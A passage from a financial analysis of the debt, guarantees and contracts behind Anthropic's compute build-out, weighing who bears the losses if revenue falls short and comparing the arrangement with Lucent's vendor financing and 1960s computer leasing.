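| Neoclouds | Future payments | About $96.8 billion of signed or reported contracts with four companies | Advance payments; other customers |
| Lenders to the chip vehicles | Principal and interest | About $73.5 billion of senior debt, and $24 billion without Broadcom's support | Broadcom for the senior debt; selling the chips |
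| Shareholders | The value of their shares | $1.5 trillion at the offering price | Little, because creditors come first |

The shareholders' row includes the stakes of Google, Amazon and Broadcom. Shareholders would lose money long before anyone else, because the share price would fall after the first bad quarter. Public investors alone paid $93.5 billion for their shares in the offering, according to Anthropic.

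Neoclouds and landlords have far less money than the large suppliers, so the same loss would hurt them more. Nscale's only other large customer is Microsoft. TeraWulf's equity was $148 million at the end of June, about a sixth of its average annual rent from Anthropic. Amazon, by contrast, could lose the $11 billion a year it gets from Anthropic and still have a very large cloud business.

### When one company is supplier, lender, guarantor and shareholder

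Suppose a supplier has $40 billion at risk, split equally among a loan, a guarantee, a block of shares and future orders. If these involve four unrelated customers, each with a 10% chance of failing, the supplier loses $4 billion on average and has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of losing the full $40 billion. If all four involve the same customer, the average loss is still $4 billion, but the chance of losing the full $40 billion is one in ten. A supplier might survive losing $4 billion a year for many years and still go bankrupt if it lost $40 billion at once.

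According to Cape Fear Advisors, Broadcom said in an April filing that Anthropic's use of the new TPU capacity is "dependent on Anthropic's continued commercial success". Repayment of the notes, payment of the guaranteed rent, the value of Broadcom's shares and Anthropic's next chip order also depend on that success.

In a general slump, the racks that Broadcom could sell to recover money would also lose value, and they would compete with Broadcom's new chips for the same few buyers.

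Amazon and Google have more protection. Valued at the offering price, Amazon's shares and notes would have to fall by about 94% before they were worth less than the $18 billion it paid. A smaller fall would mostly erase paper gains. Google's shares are similarly protected, but it could also have to pay data center rent in cash. Broadcom could lose the most relative to its gains so far, because it bought its shares at the offering price and almost all of its potential loss is in guarantees and loans.

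Apollo also has several roles. It set up the June vehicle, one of its arms holds the $0.8 billion of equity that takes the first loss, and its insurer bought senior notes. This combination of roles is less risky than Broadcom's because Broadcom would cover the senior notes.

### The critics and their precedents

Robert Leitao of Rothschild & Co called the financing a concentrated bet on two companies and worried about whether they could "generate enough revenues to support all the financing that's happened", according to KSL. If the second company is OpenAI, the bet is less concentrated in one respect, because customers who leave Anthropic may go to OpenAI. Broadcom, which sells chips to both, could then recover some of its losses. But if total spending on AI fell, neither company could make up for the other, so Leitao's argument is strongest for an industry-wide slump.

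#### Lucent

Critics of vendor financing often cite Lucent, an American maker of telephone equipment. In the late 1990s it lent money to new telecoms companies so that they could buy its products. By 2000 it had promised customers about $8.1 billion of financing, roughly a quarter of its annual revenue, although they had drawn only part of it.

In 1998 Lucent agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a customer that provided wireless internet connections to offices. In 2001 Lucent refused to lend more, and Winstar went bankrupt within weeks. American courts later found that Lucent had so much control over Winstar that it counted as an insider, and ordered Lucent to return about $188 million that Winstar had repaid. A supplier that uses its loans to push a struggling customer into buying more could therefore have to return loan repayments it has already collected.

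Lucent set aside about $3.5 billion for bad debts and customer loans in its 2001 and 2002 fiscal years, when its net losses totaled about $28 billion. Most of those losses came from write-downs, restructuring and collapsing sales as its customers stopped buying equipment. This suggests that Broadcom could lose more money if it loses future orders than if the notes aren't repaid.

Broadcom's guarantees and notes for Anthropic total up to $114.5 billion, or about a year of Broadcom's expected AI chip revenue. They are much larger relative to Broadcom's business than Lucent's loans were to its own, and they depend on one customer, whereas Lucent lent to many.

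Anthropic is a much stronger customer than Winstar was. It had almost $17 billion of revenue in one quarter, and its business brought in more cash than it used in the first half of 2026. Many of Lucent's borrowers were still building networks that few people used, whereas Anthropic was paying extra in the third quarter for more capacity at short notice. Senior lenders to the chip vehicles also have a claim on the equipment, and Anthropic's rent repays much of the debt each year.

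The telecom comparison is a good guide to what could happen to Broadcom if demand for AI collapsed, but much weaker evidence that demand will collapse.

#### Computer leasing in the 1960s

Another comparison, with the computer-leasing companies of the 1960s, is associated with Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against American mortgages before 2008. In a post on X in November 2025, Burry made the accounting argument behind the comparison. He accused the big cloud companies of inflating their current profits by spreading the cost of AI chips over too many years, and called this "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". He did not mention Anthropic or computer leasing in that post.

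The leasing companies bought IBM's System/360 computers and rented them out for less than IBM charged. They often assumed a machine would earn money for eight to ten years, but many customers signed leases for only a few years. When IBM announced its System/370 in 1970, customers had less reason to renew, and several leasing companies had to write off large parts of their fleets.

The vehicles that lease TPUs to Anthropic mostly avoid that problem. Their leases last five years, and if the rent repays the debt over that time, as the reported terms suggest, the lenders don't need the chips to be worth anything afterward. If better chips appear in 2029, Anthropic would still owe rent on the old ones while competing with labs that use newer and cheaper hardware, which could contribute to a revenue shortfall.

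Neoclouds that depend on renewals look more like the 1960s companies. CoreWeave's August loan lasts about two years longer than the average contract behind it. Anthropic's six-year contracts protect Lambda and Nscale from this mismatch, but make them depend heavily on Anthropic.

### How well the replies hold up

Dario Amodei addressed the worry about overcommitment in December 2025, saying that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which means it expects revenue to be higher in about nine out of ten cases. According to EconoTimes, the aim is to be able to meet its obligations even if demand falls short, since Anthropic has to arrange compute years before it knows how much revenue it will produce.

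The flat and moderate cases are consistent with his account, since Anthropic could pay its existing commitments for several years in either. But most of its margin of safety comes from the $117.6 billion it raised in November 2026, after he spoke. With only the cash it held in June, Anthropic would run out around the end of 2028 if revenue stayed flat. If revenue grew moderately, its cash would fall no lower than about $42 billion.

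The rule also depends on an accurate forecast. Anthropic has underestimated its compute needs, so its errors so far have been in the safer direction for lenders. But it has been selling AI for only a few years, during a boom, which makes the 10th percentile of revenue hard to estimate. Even with a perfect forecast, revenue would have a one-in-ten chance of falling below that level. Anthropic would also have to apply the rule to every new contract, because if it signed contracts sized for fast growth and its revenue then stalled, it would run out of cash.

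Anthropic's claim to earn more than two dollars for every dollar it spends on computing infrastructure is less reassuring. To keep that ratio while paying its commitments, it would need at least $141 billion of revenue in the twelve months to September 2027, more than twice its third-quarter rate. It would then need an average of $234 billion a year through 2030. The next table gives revenue per dollar of compute in each case.

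| Twelve months to September | Flat | Moderate growth | Fast growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | $0.96 | $1.25 | $1.53 |
| 2028 | $0.58 | $0.98 | $1.48 |
| 2029 | $0.58 | $1.27 | $2.00 |
| 2030 | $0.58 | $1.65 | $2.00 |

The ratio falls below two dollars in every case for the first two years. It measures how profitable Anthropic's compute has been recently, before most of its signed contracts began, so a company could report a ratio above two shortly before its bills doubled.

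Creditors' best chance of recovering their money is for others to reuse the chips and sites, but this would work only in some circumstances. If Anthropic lost its customers to competitors, those competitors would need capacity, and a finished data center with a power connection would be valuable. Google could use the TPUs in its own business, and it has been renting capacity from SpaceX, which suggests that it was short of compute in 2026.

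Suppose Broadcom took over leases with $29 billion of rent left. It would lose about $2.9 billion if it could rent the racks out for 90% of what Anthropic had agreed to pay, and about $20.3 billion if it got only 30%. The higher rent is plausible if one lab fails while demand for AI stays strong, and the lower one if AI spending falls everywhere.

Buildings should hold their value better than chips, because the next tenant can install new hardware. A landlord would still owe interest while it looked for a new tenant, and might have to accept lower rent. Owners of sites with secure power would probably find tenants first. A neocloud with three-year-old GPUs and an expired contract could have little to offer its lenders.
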